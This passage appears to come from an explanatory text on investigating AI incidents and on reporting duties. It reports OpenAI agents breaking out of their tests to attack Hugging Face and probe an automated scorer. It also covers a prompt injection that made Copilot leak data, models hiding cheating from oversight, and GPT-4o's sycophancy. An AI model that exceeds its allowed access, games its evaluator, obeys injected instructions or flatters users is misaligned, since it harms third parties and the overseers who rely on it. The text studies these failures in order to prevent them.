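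In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees with OpenAI's treatment of the problem as mostly prosaic. He also criticises its technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. OpenAI's shorter summary quotes the models at length, but it also leaves out the employees' reasoning.

His reading gives weight to facts that the operational reading leaves out, such as agents dividing up work and persuading one another. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The agents' motive supports that view. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so removing answers from the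 internet would have left much of the motive intact.

But the hundredfold reduction counts against treating prosaic measures as minor. It doesn't settle the matter either, because of the number of agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 20,000 agents and one in 50 attacks something outside its task:

20,000 × 1/50 = 400 agents

400 × 1/100 = 4 agents after a hundredfold reduction

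If the agents can share passwords, one success among those four may be enough to let in the rest. The company would still need to keep the agents apart, watch them and stop the run when something goes wrong. The finding about model behaviour makes the operational failures more serious, because a late response would allow more harm.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs were outside their scope.

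The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They estimated that these covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), they did not get access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, so they could not run it again under other conditions, for example to see whether an agent would join the attack without pressure from the others.

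Many records were too long for the three reviewers to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, do much of the analysis. They tried to check its work by hand, but it made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their count of agents and messages is probably more reliable than their account of motives, which depended more on which examples the model chose.

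OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. The reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the omissions they mark. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They also acknowledge that, when making judgement calls in drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future.

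The review's limited scope is a bigger problem for judging responsibility than its possible errors. The review is good evidence that the agents cooperated and knew they were exceeding their task, but it contains almost nothing on why staff let the tests continue. Most of what outsiders know about the decisions of late May, 27 June and 7 July comes from the company that made them. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident, it placed its own review under its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

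Official investigators may be able to fill the gap, since they can demand internal messages that an invited reviewer can only request. In early November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues listed inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. All were still in progress, and none had yet determined who was at fault.

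### Does a systems explanation excuse anyone?

Critics object that systems explanations leave nobody responsible. If a break-in results from the relations among a model, a service, an alarm and a reporting line, it can seem that nobody did it. Kroll and colleagues discuss a version of this as the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it.

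OpenAI's account gives the objection some support. OpenAI attributes part of the incident to weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs, but it doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew. Readers therefore can't tell who could have stopped the tests.

Defenders of the systems view reply that a proper analysis shows who had the power to act. The team that saw the board in May could have reported it. Mowshowitz writes that the team chose not to, but OpenAI's account establishes only that the leaders responsible in July didn't know. The on-call staff could have advised stopping the run. Whoever approved the restart had more power than they did, and also more evidence, because responders had already found an intruder in control of an internal service. Senior executives could have decided months earlier who must be told when an agent leaves its test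 environment.

An explanation that ended with "the model cheated" would leave out all of these people. Nguyen and colleagues similarly worry that the word "rogue" could make the model a moral crumple zone. On this evidence, the objection succeeds against a systems explanation that stops at "the process was weak", but not against one that also identifies who designed the process and who could have changed it.

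Blame depends on whether someone had the power to act, what they knew, and what others could reasonably expect of them. The on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were using an internal service to move through the network. They may not have known that agents had gained administrator control of it the day before. OpenAI reports that its responders found this only in July. If the staff had no rule for such a case, much of the blame belongs to those who should have written one, but if they had a rule and ignored it, they deserve more of the blame.

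OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in its summary it writes that they "should" have. By using "should", OpenAI admits that it fell short of a standard, not just that an earlier response was possible, though the wording doesn't specify whose failure it was.

Many safety specialists favour a "blameless" culture, in which investigators try to improve the system instead of punishing individuals. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that do this while also making clear who is accountable for decisions. For example, an engineer could report her own mistake without fear of punishment, while a director could still lose his post for having left a major safety decision to whoever was on call.

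In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says that the law on hacking by AI is unclear, and that the offence requires someone to hack a website knowingly. A prosecutor could find it hard to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because it may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A civil negligence claim would depend on whether the company took reasonable care, so the warnings of May and June would matter a great deal. A court could find a company liable without finding any one employee especially blameworthy, or find nobody guilty of a crime even though several people had acted badly.

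Whoever can remove a hazard has a duty to do so, whether or not they were at fault. JFrog, which makes the compromised software, worked with OpenAI to check repairs to the flaws that agents had exploited. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, although it was the victim. These steps were too urgent to wait for a court to decide who was at fault, and taking them was not an admission of blame.

OpenAI has the largest share of this duty because it controls the model, the tests and the rules for stopping them. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, requested $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, and the release of details of the attack for others in the industry to study. The computing resources would partly compensate for harm, which is easier to justify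 if OpenAI was at fault, while the details would help other companies protect themselves whoever was to blame.

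## Records, access and reporting duties

The attack details that Hugging Face's chief executive requested would come mostly from the agents' logs. Logs can show what the agents did, but not who at OpenAI approved restarting the tests or what that person knew. To examine more than the model, an investigator needs several kinds of evidence, usually from more than one organisation.

### What an investigator needs

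The hypothetical death in the emergency department illustrates the purpose of each kind of evidence. The triage assistant suggested level 4 for a man with sepsis, a nurse accepted the suggestion, and the man died after waiting four hours.

| Evidence | A question that needs it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What had the nurse entered when the assistant suggested level 4? | Vendor and hospital |
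| System documentation | How did the vendor intend the assistant to treat a missing reading? | Vendor |
| Tool permissions | Could the assistant move a patient in the queue without the nurse? | Hospital's IT staff |
| Change history | When did the treatment of missing readings change? | Vendor |
| Approval and escalation records | Who classified the update as minor, and did anyone object? | Vendor's managers |
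| Interviews | Why did the nurse think level 4 was safe? | The nurse |

An investigator with access only to the vendor could discover that the update had changed how the model handles missing readings. She would not learn that nurses skip readings on busy nights, or that nobody had told them about the change. She might reasonably conclude that the whole problem was in the model.

Tool permissions matter most for agents, because they determine how much damage a mistake can do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that altered the system until the computer was unusable. To prevent this from happening again, the user would need to know whether he had given the agent those permissions or it had obtained them some other way.

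A change history is useful even when every change looks harmless. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. If so, the flattery was an emergent property, and testing the changes one at a time would have missed it. An investigator could check by rerunning the model with different changes removed, but she would need a full list of the changes. She would also need a lot of computing time, since five changes would give 32 possible versions.

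Interviews show what people believed, but people's memories change once they know how events turned out. Investigators can check interviews against dated messages, for example to find out when OpenAI's researchers learned of the message boards.

### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell and his co-authors sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. *System factors* are development choices that stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). *Contextual factors* are specific to each use: how the user defines the task, which tools the agent has, and what information it finds.

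*Cognitive errors* are visible faults in how the agent does the task. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or make a sound choice and carry it out wrongly. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscribers pay every month, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or forget to handle failed payments. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks as a person does.

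The framework's main case is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Researchers discovered that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. They told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues identify a factor of each type:

- **System**: the scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious text nor stopped the confidential data from leaving.
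- **Contextual**: the assistant could read an inbox in which an outsider could place instructions.
- **Cognitive**: the model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

Public information can't settle which cognitive error occurred, but the repair depends on which one it was. Marking each piece of text with its source could help a model that confuses an email with its user's request, but would do much less for one that distinguishes the two and still obeys the email. The model's written reasoning might help investigators identify the error, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Ezell and his co-authors cite research finding that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Investigators therefore need to compare the reasoning with the agent's actions.

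Sorting causes this way helps show who can act. A developer can improve the filters, while the organisation using the agent can limit what it reads. The categories overlap, and the paper advises analysts to choose whichever one helps them find a fix.

From a systems perspective, the framework has two weaknesses. It draws on methods from the study of human error and still describes incidents as arising from a "chain of causes", in which system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors and then to harm. A chain can't easily represent a loop like the one between the housing office's target and its caseworkers' checks, because an analyst would have to choose one of them as the beginning.

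The other weakness is that the system factors cover design much better than management. The framework is partly modelled on HFACS, a scheme that aviation investigators use to classify causes at four levels, including organisational influences and unsafe supervision. The AI framework has no equivalent category for understaffing, a rushed launch or a warning that managers ignored.

In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a modification of the system prompt. The framework correctly classifies the modification as a system factor, but an investigator would also want to know who could make such a change and whether anyone else had to approve it. She could add a category for management, since the authors say their list is incomplete and should grow.

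### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it. A report should include the exact version of the model and system, any non-sensitive settings, the tools involved and what they allowed the agent to do, and redacted logs.

Developers and deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, should keep much more:

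- complete logs of what went into and came out of each part of the system, with times and version numbers
- documents on training, testing and safeguards, with a log of changes for each new version
- records of how the agent got access to each tool, what it tried to do, and the state of the tool before and after.

For severe incidents, developers should also let investigators access the model securely to reconstruct what happened. The outside reviewers at OpenAI lacked such access to the unreleased model.

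Deleting logs too soon can make an investigation impossible. In 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. If a company deletes its agents' logs after 30 days and does not link its agents to a break-in until 20 July, it will have no logs from before 20 June. At OpenAI, such a rule would have erased the logs behind the first sighting of the message board in late May.

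Ezell and his co-authors recommend that companies keep records for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and keep records longer for risky uses such as financial decisions. They also suggest limiting who can have an agreement under which the AI company stores nothing. Some business customers have these agreements, which may make a full investigation impossible.

Their list leaves out approval and escalation records. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) want organisations to preserve evidence of changes to safeguards, the risks that managers accepted, who oversaw the system, and the intended routes for approvals and warnings. These records can be short. A few lines could have recorded who approved the restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July, what evidence they had seen and whether anyone disagreed. Such records would also contain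 far less private information than 70,000 messages between agents.

### Incidents that nobody counts

Even well-kept records are of little use to other organisations if nobody recognises an event as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues find that definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must occur. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts near misses. A wrong refusal that the housing office's caseworker caught in time could have entered the database but would not have met the OECD's definition.

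Counting incidents is also difficult. The health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs could count as one incident, one for each hospital that used it, or one for each patient who missed out on care. The choice could greatly change a year's total even though the harm is the same.

There are also various schemes for classifying incidents, some by cause and others by harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several, but its editors have not applied any of them to every case. Sidhu and colleagues think multiple schemes can be useful because they help answer different questions. They are more concerned about conflicting legal definitions, which determine who has to report what.

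Public databases have a more basic limitation: they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs, system documentation or details of tools. Ezell and colleagues cite an example of two crashes involving the same type of self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the software misidentified a stop sign. A database could record the same technical cause and type of harm for both, although they need different repairs. News coverage also favours striking events, so a wrongly refused rent claim is seldom reported. The databases are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but they don't reliably show how often.

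According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May, weeks before the break-in. A reporting scheme that covered only actual harm would have recorded nothing until July.

Automatic monitoring can't fill the gap alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure leaves out failures that neither people nor monitors noticed. It is also weak evidence about harms such as unfair refusals, for which providers may have no automatic signal. Someone who loses her rent support because of a software error may be the only person who knows about the error.

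People's reports also have to reach someone who can act. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only four included explicit routes for employees to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Companies may also have unpublished procedures. A published route doesn't guarantee that reports reach the right people, since OpenAI is one of the four and its leaders did not hear about the message board in May.

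Sidhu and colleagues propose a report form that partly addresses these problems. The reporter marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and can correct them in later reports. The list of suspected factors includes organisational context and gaps in governance as well as the data and the model. This makes the form broader than Ezell's framework, though ticking a factor only gives investigators a reason to look further. Requiring a form for every minor incident would burden both companies and regulators. The argument for requiring one is that some harms look trivial individually and are serious only when added together.

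### Which duties apply in December 2026

Four sets of rules require companies to report AI incidents or soon will.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Who must report | How far the rules reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In force, but apparently with very few systems to cover | Providers of high-risk systems | Mainly the system; the deployer's own duties come later |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | In operation for developers that signed it | The developer | The model's outputs and what contributed to them |
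| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of frontier models | Specified events involving the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same events as in California |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, to report serious incidents that its high-risk system contributes to. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious harm. The definition of a serious incident also covers breaches of fundamental rights, so it could include discrimination in a benefits system, but it does not include near misses.

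It is unclear whether this duty applies yet. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. But the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only three sections of the AI Act's third chapter. Article 73 is elsewhere in the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026.

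However, the duty may apply to almost no systems. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly after that date. On a literal reading, this exempts every high-risk system in use in December 2026. A cautious provider would report a death anyway, and other laws, such as those on medical devices, may require a report.

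The amended Act gives providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. A system like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could therefore operate for more than three years before its provider had to report a serious incident under the Act.

Reporting duties are harder to apply to deployers than to providers. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 is intended for both, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). But the article that sets out deployers' own duties is in one of the postponed sections. In the hospital case, the vendor could report that its model had rated a patient too low, while the hospital kept the evidence that nurses often skipped readings.

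In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the amending law does not postpone it. The voluntary code of practice is a way to show compliance, and it requires signatories to do a root-cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues quoted the third draft, which called for the chain of events, the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". They noted that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis.

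Those words allow a broad or a narrow answer. A developer could give the narrow answer that a model attacked another company because its training had rewarded persistence. A broad answer could add that staff had seen warnings and let the test continue, but that explains why the output did harm more than why the model generated it. A developer that wanted to leave its managers out of the report could therefore defend the narrow answer.

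**California and New York.** SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury
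- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind, deception, can be reportable before anyone suffers harm, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. The list is so narrow that it might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by about 700 agents, even though the law concerns the dangers of the most capable models. The break-in is not known to have killed or injured anyone, so it would probably have to qualify as deception. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that got round their restrictions had deceived OpenAI, whether a hacking test was designed to elicit that behaviour, and how much the risk had increased.

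New York first planned to tie reporting to very large losses, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The final version of the RAISE Act uses California's definition instead. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That definition does not cover an organisational failure by itself. If a warning does not reach the people who can stop a test, the developer has nothing to report until one of the four listed events occurs.

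### Privacy, trade secrets and liability

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. An agent's log may include its user's emails, bank details or medical questions, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people even after names are replaced with codes. System documentation can show competitors how to build the same product. A frank account of a mistake can become evidence in a lawsuit, and Ezell and colleagues think that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents at all.

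Giving different people different levels of access resolves part of the conflict. The public could see a redacted report, and investigators could examine the full logs under secure conditions. But outsiders would have to trust the investigators, who may lack the technical expertise. Ezell and his co-authors suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends, so that others can check at least some of the conclusions.

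Liability is harder to deal with, and aviation has the most experience with it. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash cannot be used as evidence in a suit for damages. The Board may publish relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the recording itself.

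American pilots, mechanics and controllers can also report near misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

In the EU, by contrast, a company that candidly describes its own failings to the Commission's AI Office is informing a body that could fine it. The office, which supervises some AI systems, must protect business secrets when it gives companies access to its files. But the European Parliament and Council specify that this does not prevent the office from using information it needs to prove an infringement.

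Anonymity would be harder to protect in an AI version of aviation's reporting scheme. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so NASA can usually hide who sent a report. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of an unreleased model's behaviour could identify both the company and the team. An independent body might have to hold back such reports until it had several similar ones.

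Critics could also fear that confidentiality would help companies hide their mistakes. Aviation rules address this by protecting what people tell safety investigators, but not the underlying facts. A mechanic's report to NASA stays confidential, but a court can still demand the maintenance record. Under a similar rule for AI, an engineer could explain in confidence why she let a test continue, and a court could still obtain the record of who approved its restart.

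## Root-cause analysis and the systems approach on the same failure

The EU's code of practice requires *root-cause analysis*, a family of methods for working back from an incident to its underlying causes. Safety engineers used these methods long before anyone applied systems thinking to AI. The two approaches are easiest to compare on a single failure. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT excessively flattering, is a good example because the company published two explanations of it and its employees gave reporters a third.

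### The test for a root cause

To test a candidate root cause, investigators ask whether the incident would have happened without it and whether correcting it would stop similar ones. A factor can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the housing office would probably have accepted the cleaner's claim if her employer had laid out its payslips differently, but changing those payslips would protect only that employer's staff.

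One weakness of the test is that several factors may pass it. The cleaner would also have kept her flat if the model had read the payslip correctly, if the screen had shown the caseworker the income figure, or if he had been able to spend ten minutes on her file. The test gives no basis for calling one of these the root cause and the others mere conditions.

Another weakness is that the analyst chooses where to stop asking why. Suppose the model misread the payslip because its training data contained few similar payslips, and the vendor had bought all its data from one payroll company because that was cheap. Each of these reasons could be named as the root cause. It is practical to stop at something one's own organisation can change, but then the vendor's analyst may name the training data while the office's analyst names the four-minute target.

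### Five whys, fishbones and fault trees

The *five whys* is a method from Toyota. The analyst asks why the incident happened, then asks why about each answer until she reaches a cause worth correcting. Five is only a rule of thumb. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, gave the example of a machine that stopped because a fuse had blown. The fuse blew because a bearing lacked oil, the bearing lacked oil because the pump was weak, and the pump was weak because its shaft had worn. The shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scrap. If someone replaced only the fuse, the new one would soon blow too.

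A *fishbone diagram*, or Ishikawa diagram, has the problem at the fish's head and a category of causes on each bone, such as people, methods, equipment and environment. A team lists possible causes in every category, which keeps it from following the first plausible chain of causes and overlooking the rest. However, the diagram doesn't show how causes on different bones affect one another. The housing office's target and its caseworkers' hurried checks could appear on separate bones with nothing connecting them.

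Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the *fault tree* in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and breaks it down into the events that could produce it. Events under an AND gate must all occur, while any one event under an OR gate is enough. Carlson (2024), in *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems*, proposes calculating the probability of a hazard from such trees. If the events are independent, the formulas are:

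P(AND) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

Suppose the housing office's software also reads bank statements. It misreads the payslip in 2% of files and the bank statement in 1%, and either error leads to a wrongful refusal unless the caseworker notices. He misses 10% of errors.

Either misreading: 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298

Misreading that the caseworker misses: 0.0298 × 0.10 = 0.00298, or about 30 files in 10,000

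A *minimal cut set* is a combination of events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were missing. The two in this tree are a misread payslip that the caseworker doesn't catch and a misread bank statement that he doesn't catch. Better reading of payslips protects against only the first, while better checking protects against both.

Cut sets also help with a case that the simple test gets wrong. If the software misreads both documents in the same file, and correcting either error alone would still leave a wrongful refusal, then neither error passes the test, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither was a cause. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies a more careful definition of causation, developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and shows how minimal cut sets give rise to actual causes.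 Analysts can therefore use a fault tree to explain why something went wrong as well as to identify what could go wrong.

### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains an update partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several *reward signals*, and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

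The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked promising on its own, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model was *sycophantic*, trying to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

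OpenAI checked the combined version in four ways before releasing it. The results in the table come from OpenAI's own account and from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
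| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users liked it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether its behaviour seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not become part of the release process.

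Managers therefore had to weigh good measurements against some testers' impressions. They released the update, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version.

The two accounts differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These statements could both be true if nobody turned the discussion into a formal objection. The difference matters for the diagnosis because, if managers had heard the problem described by name, better detection would have helped less than giving testers the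 power to delay a release.

### Two sets of whys

An analyst can start the five whys by asking why the model came to flatter people or why it was released. OpenAI's statements support most of the answers that follow from either question, though the last answer in each case involves some interpretation.

| | From the training | From the release |
|---|---|---|
| First why | ChatGPT flattered people because training had made agreeable answers more likely | People got a flattering model because managers approved it |
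| Second why | The main reward signal, which restrained flattery, had lost influence | The tests and the trial looked good, and only some testers had doubts |
| Third why | Several changes, including the reward for good ratings, had weakened it | No test measured flattery |
| Fourth why | Engineers had included those changes because each looked beneficial individually | Research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process |
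| Fifth why | OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term approval | OpenAI did not treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to block a release |
| Correction | Change the reward signals | Add a test for sycophancy that can block a release |

OpenAI's own explanations were divided in a similar way. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its list of repairs began with training techniques and system prompts, though it also promised broader testing. The second, three days later, spent much more space on why the review had missed the problem and how the release process would change. OpenAI had not necessarily changed its mind, since the first mainly explained the model's behavior and the second mainly explained the failure to catch it.

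Both root causes appear to pass the first half of the test, since a different reward or a stricter release rule would probably have kept this update from users. The training explanation does less well on the second half, preventing the same kind of incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI restored. That version predated the new reward signal, so removing the signal could not have been enough to prevent excessive flattery.

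This doesn't rule out users' ratings as a cause. OpenAI called the April signal "additional", and its first explanation suggests that it already used ratings in some way. A broader root cause, such as any heavy reliance on immediate approval, could explain both versions. But broadening a root cause to cover another case makes it harder to test and gives engineers less specific guidance on what to change.

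A release test for sycophancy would do more to prevent a recurrence, because it could also have caught the March version, depending on the pass mark. The chain of whys ends before anyone asks who would set the pass mark and what pressures that person would be under.

### A fault tree for the update

The top event is that a markedly sycophantic update reaches all users. Five events are enough for a small tree:

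- **A**: training adds a reward for answers that users rate highly.
- **B**: other changes in the update push further towards agreeable answers.
- **C**: no test for sycophancy can block the release.
- **D**: the expert testers notice nothing wrong.
- **E**: the testers have doubts, but managers release the update anyway.

The top event requires A, B, C, and either D or E. This follows OpenAI's account that the changes caused the problem in combination. If the new reward had been enough by itself, B would not be in the tree.

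The tree has two minimal cut sets, {A, B, C, D} and {A, B, C, E}. The second occurred in April. Each of its four events passes the counterfactual test, because preventing any one of them would have stopped this release. The tree therefore shows four root causes and does not rank them.

One possible repair is for managers to heed their testers, which would prevent E. The first cut set hasn't happened, but it shows that a bad update could still get through if the testers notice nothing, which is plausible for a subtle change in tone. Preventing C would block both cut sets.

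Under C, the test must also be able to stop a release. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block launches. A new sycophancy test used the same way might not have changed the decision to release.

The tree is weakest when analysts add probabilities. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic and that managers override their testers on one update in five. If these are independent:

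0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2% of updates

But managers are more likely to override testers when users love the new version, and users may love it because it flatters them. If managers override the testers on 80% of sycophantic updates:

0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8% of updates

The figures are invented, but a real analysis could contain the same error. A skilled analyst can correct it by adding a *common cause*, an event that appears in more than one branch, and dropping the formula for independent events, but only if she realises that the branches are connected.

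### Tracing control and feedback

An analyst using the systems approach looks for such connections by listing what each party controlled and what it could find out, as in the hospital case.

| Who | What they controlled | What they learned from | What this left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | The weight of each reward signal | Users' ratings and test scores | Whether a pleasing answer was a good one |
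| Expert testers | Their advice on the release | Conversations with the new version | A measurement to set against the trial results |
| Managers | Whether to release the update | Test scores, the trial, the testers' impressions | A measure of flattery, and effects that take weeks to appear |
| Users | Their ratings, and whether they came back | The answers they received | How the model had changed |

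Users' approval appears twice in this table, as a reward in training and as the main evidence for release. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers help people, so the trial wasn't an independent check on the training. The housing manager made a similar mistake when she took her caseworkers' silence as evidence that the software was accurate.

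The company's measures of success made this worse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, daily and weekly return rates to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025. Four employees said that people in the trial were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI chose. Someone who enjoys being told that his business idea is brilliant may well return the next morning. A manager could therefore mistake ratings, preferences and return rates for three independent pieces of evidence when all three reflected the same flattery.

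Nothing in this arrangement had broken. The thumbs ratings recorded what people liked, the trial correctly showed that they preferred the new version, and managers gave measurements more weight than impressions, which is often sensible. But nobody received information about whether people were better off after weeks of such conversations. In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

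The same relations may have operated across several updates. People rate the current version, their ratings help train the next one, and that version does well in a trial because it has more of what people rated highly. This would help explain why the March version was already too flattering. OpenAI could test this hypothesis by measuring sycophancy in every GPT-4o version since the model's launch in May 2024.

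This analysis suggests corrections that neither set of whys produced. OpenAI could show a sample of conversations to people who weren't being flattered in them, or ask trial users a month later whether the advice had been good. It could give the final decision on the model's behaviour to a manager whose success doesn't depend on how often users return. Before reverting to an older version, it could check whether that version has the same fault.

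| Method | What it found | What it missed | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys, from the training | Too much reward for short-term approval | Why the review let the update through | Different reward signals |
| Five whys, from the release | No test for sycophancy with power to block | Why training favoured flattery | A blocking test |
| Fault tree | Four events that had to coincide, and a second route to release | The link between flattery and good trial results | A test that works even if testers notice nothing |
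| Control and feedback | The same approval both shaped the model and justified its release | How much each training change contributed | Evidence that doesn't depend on users' immediate approval |

The last method omits something important to an engineer, because a map of control and feedback can't show which reward signal to reduce or by how much. The emergency repair didn't need causal analysis, since the company changed the system prompt and started the rollback before it had an explanation.

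### What OpenAI changed, and what came afterwards

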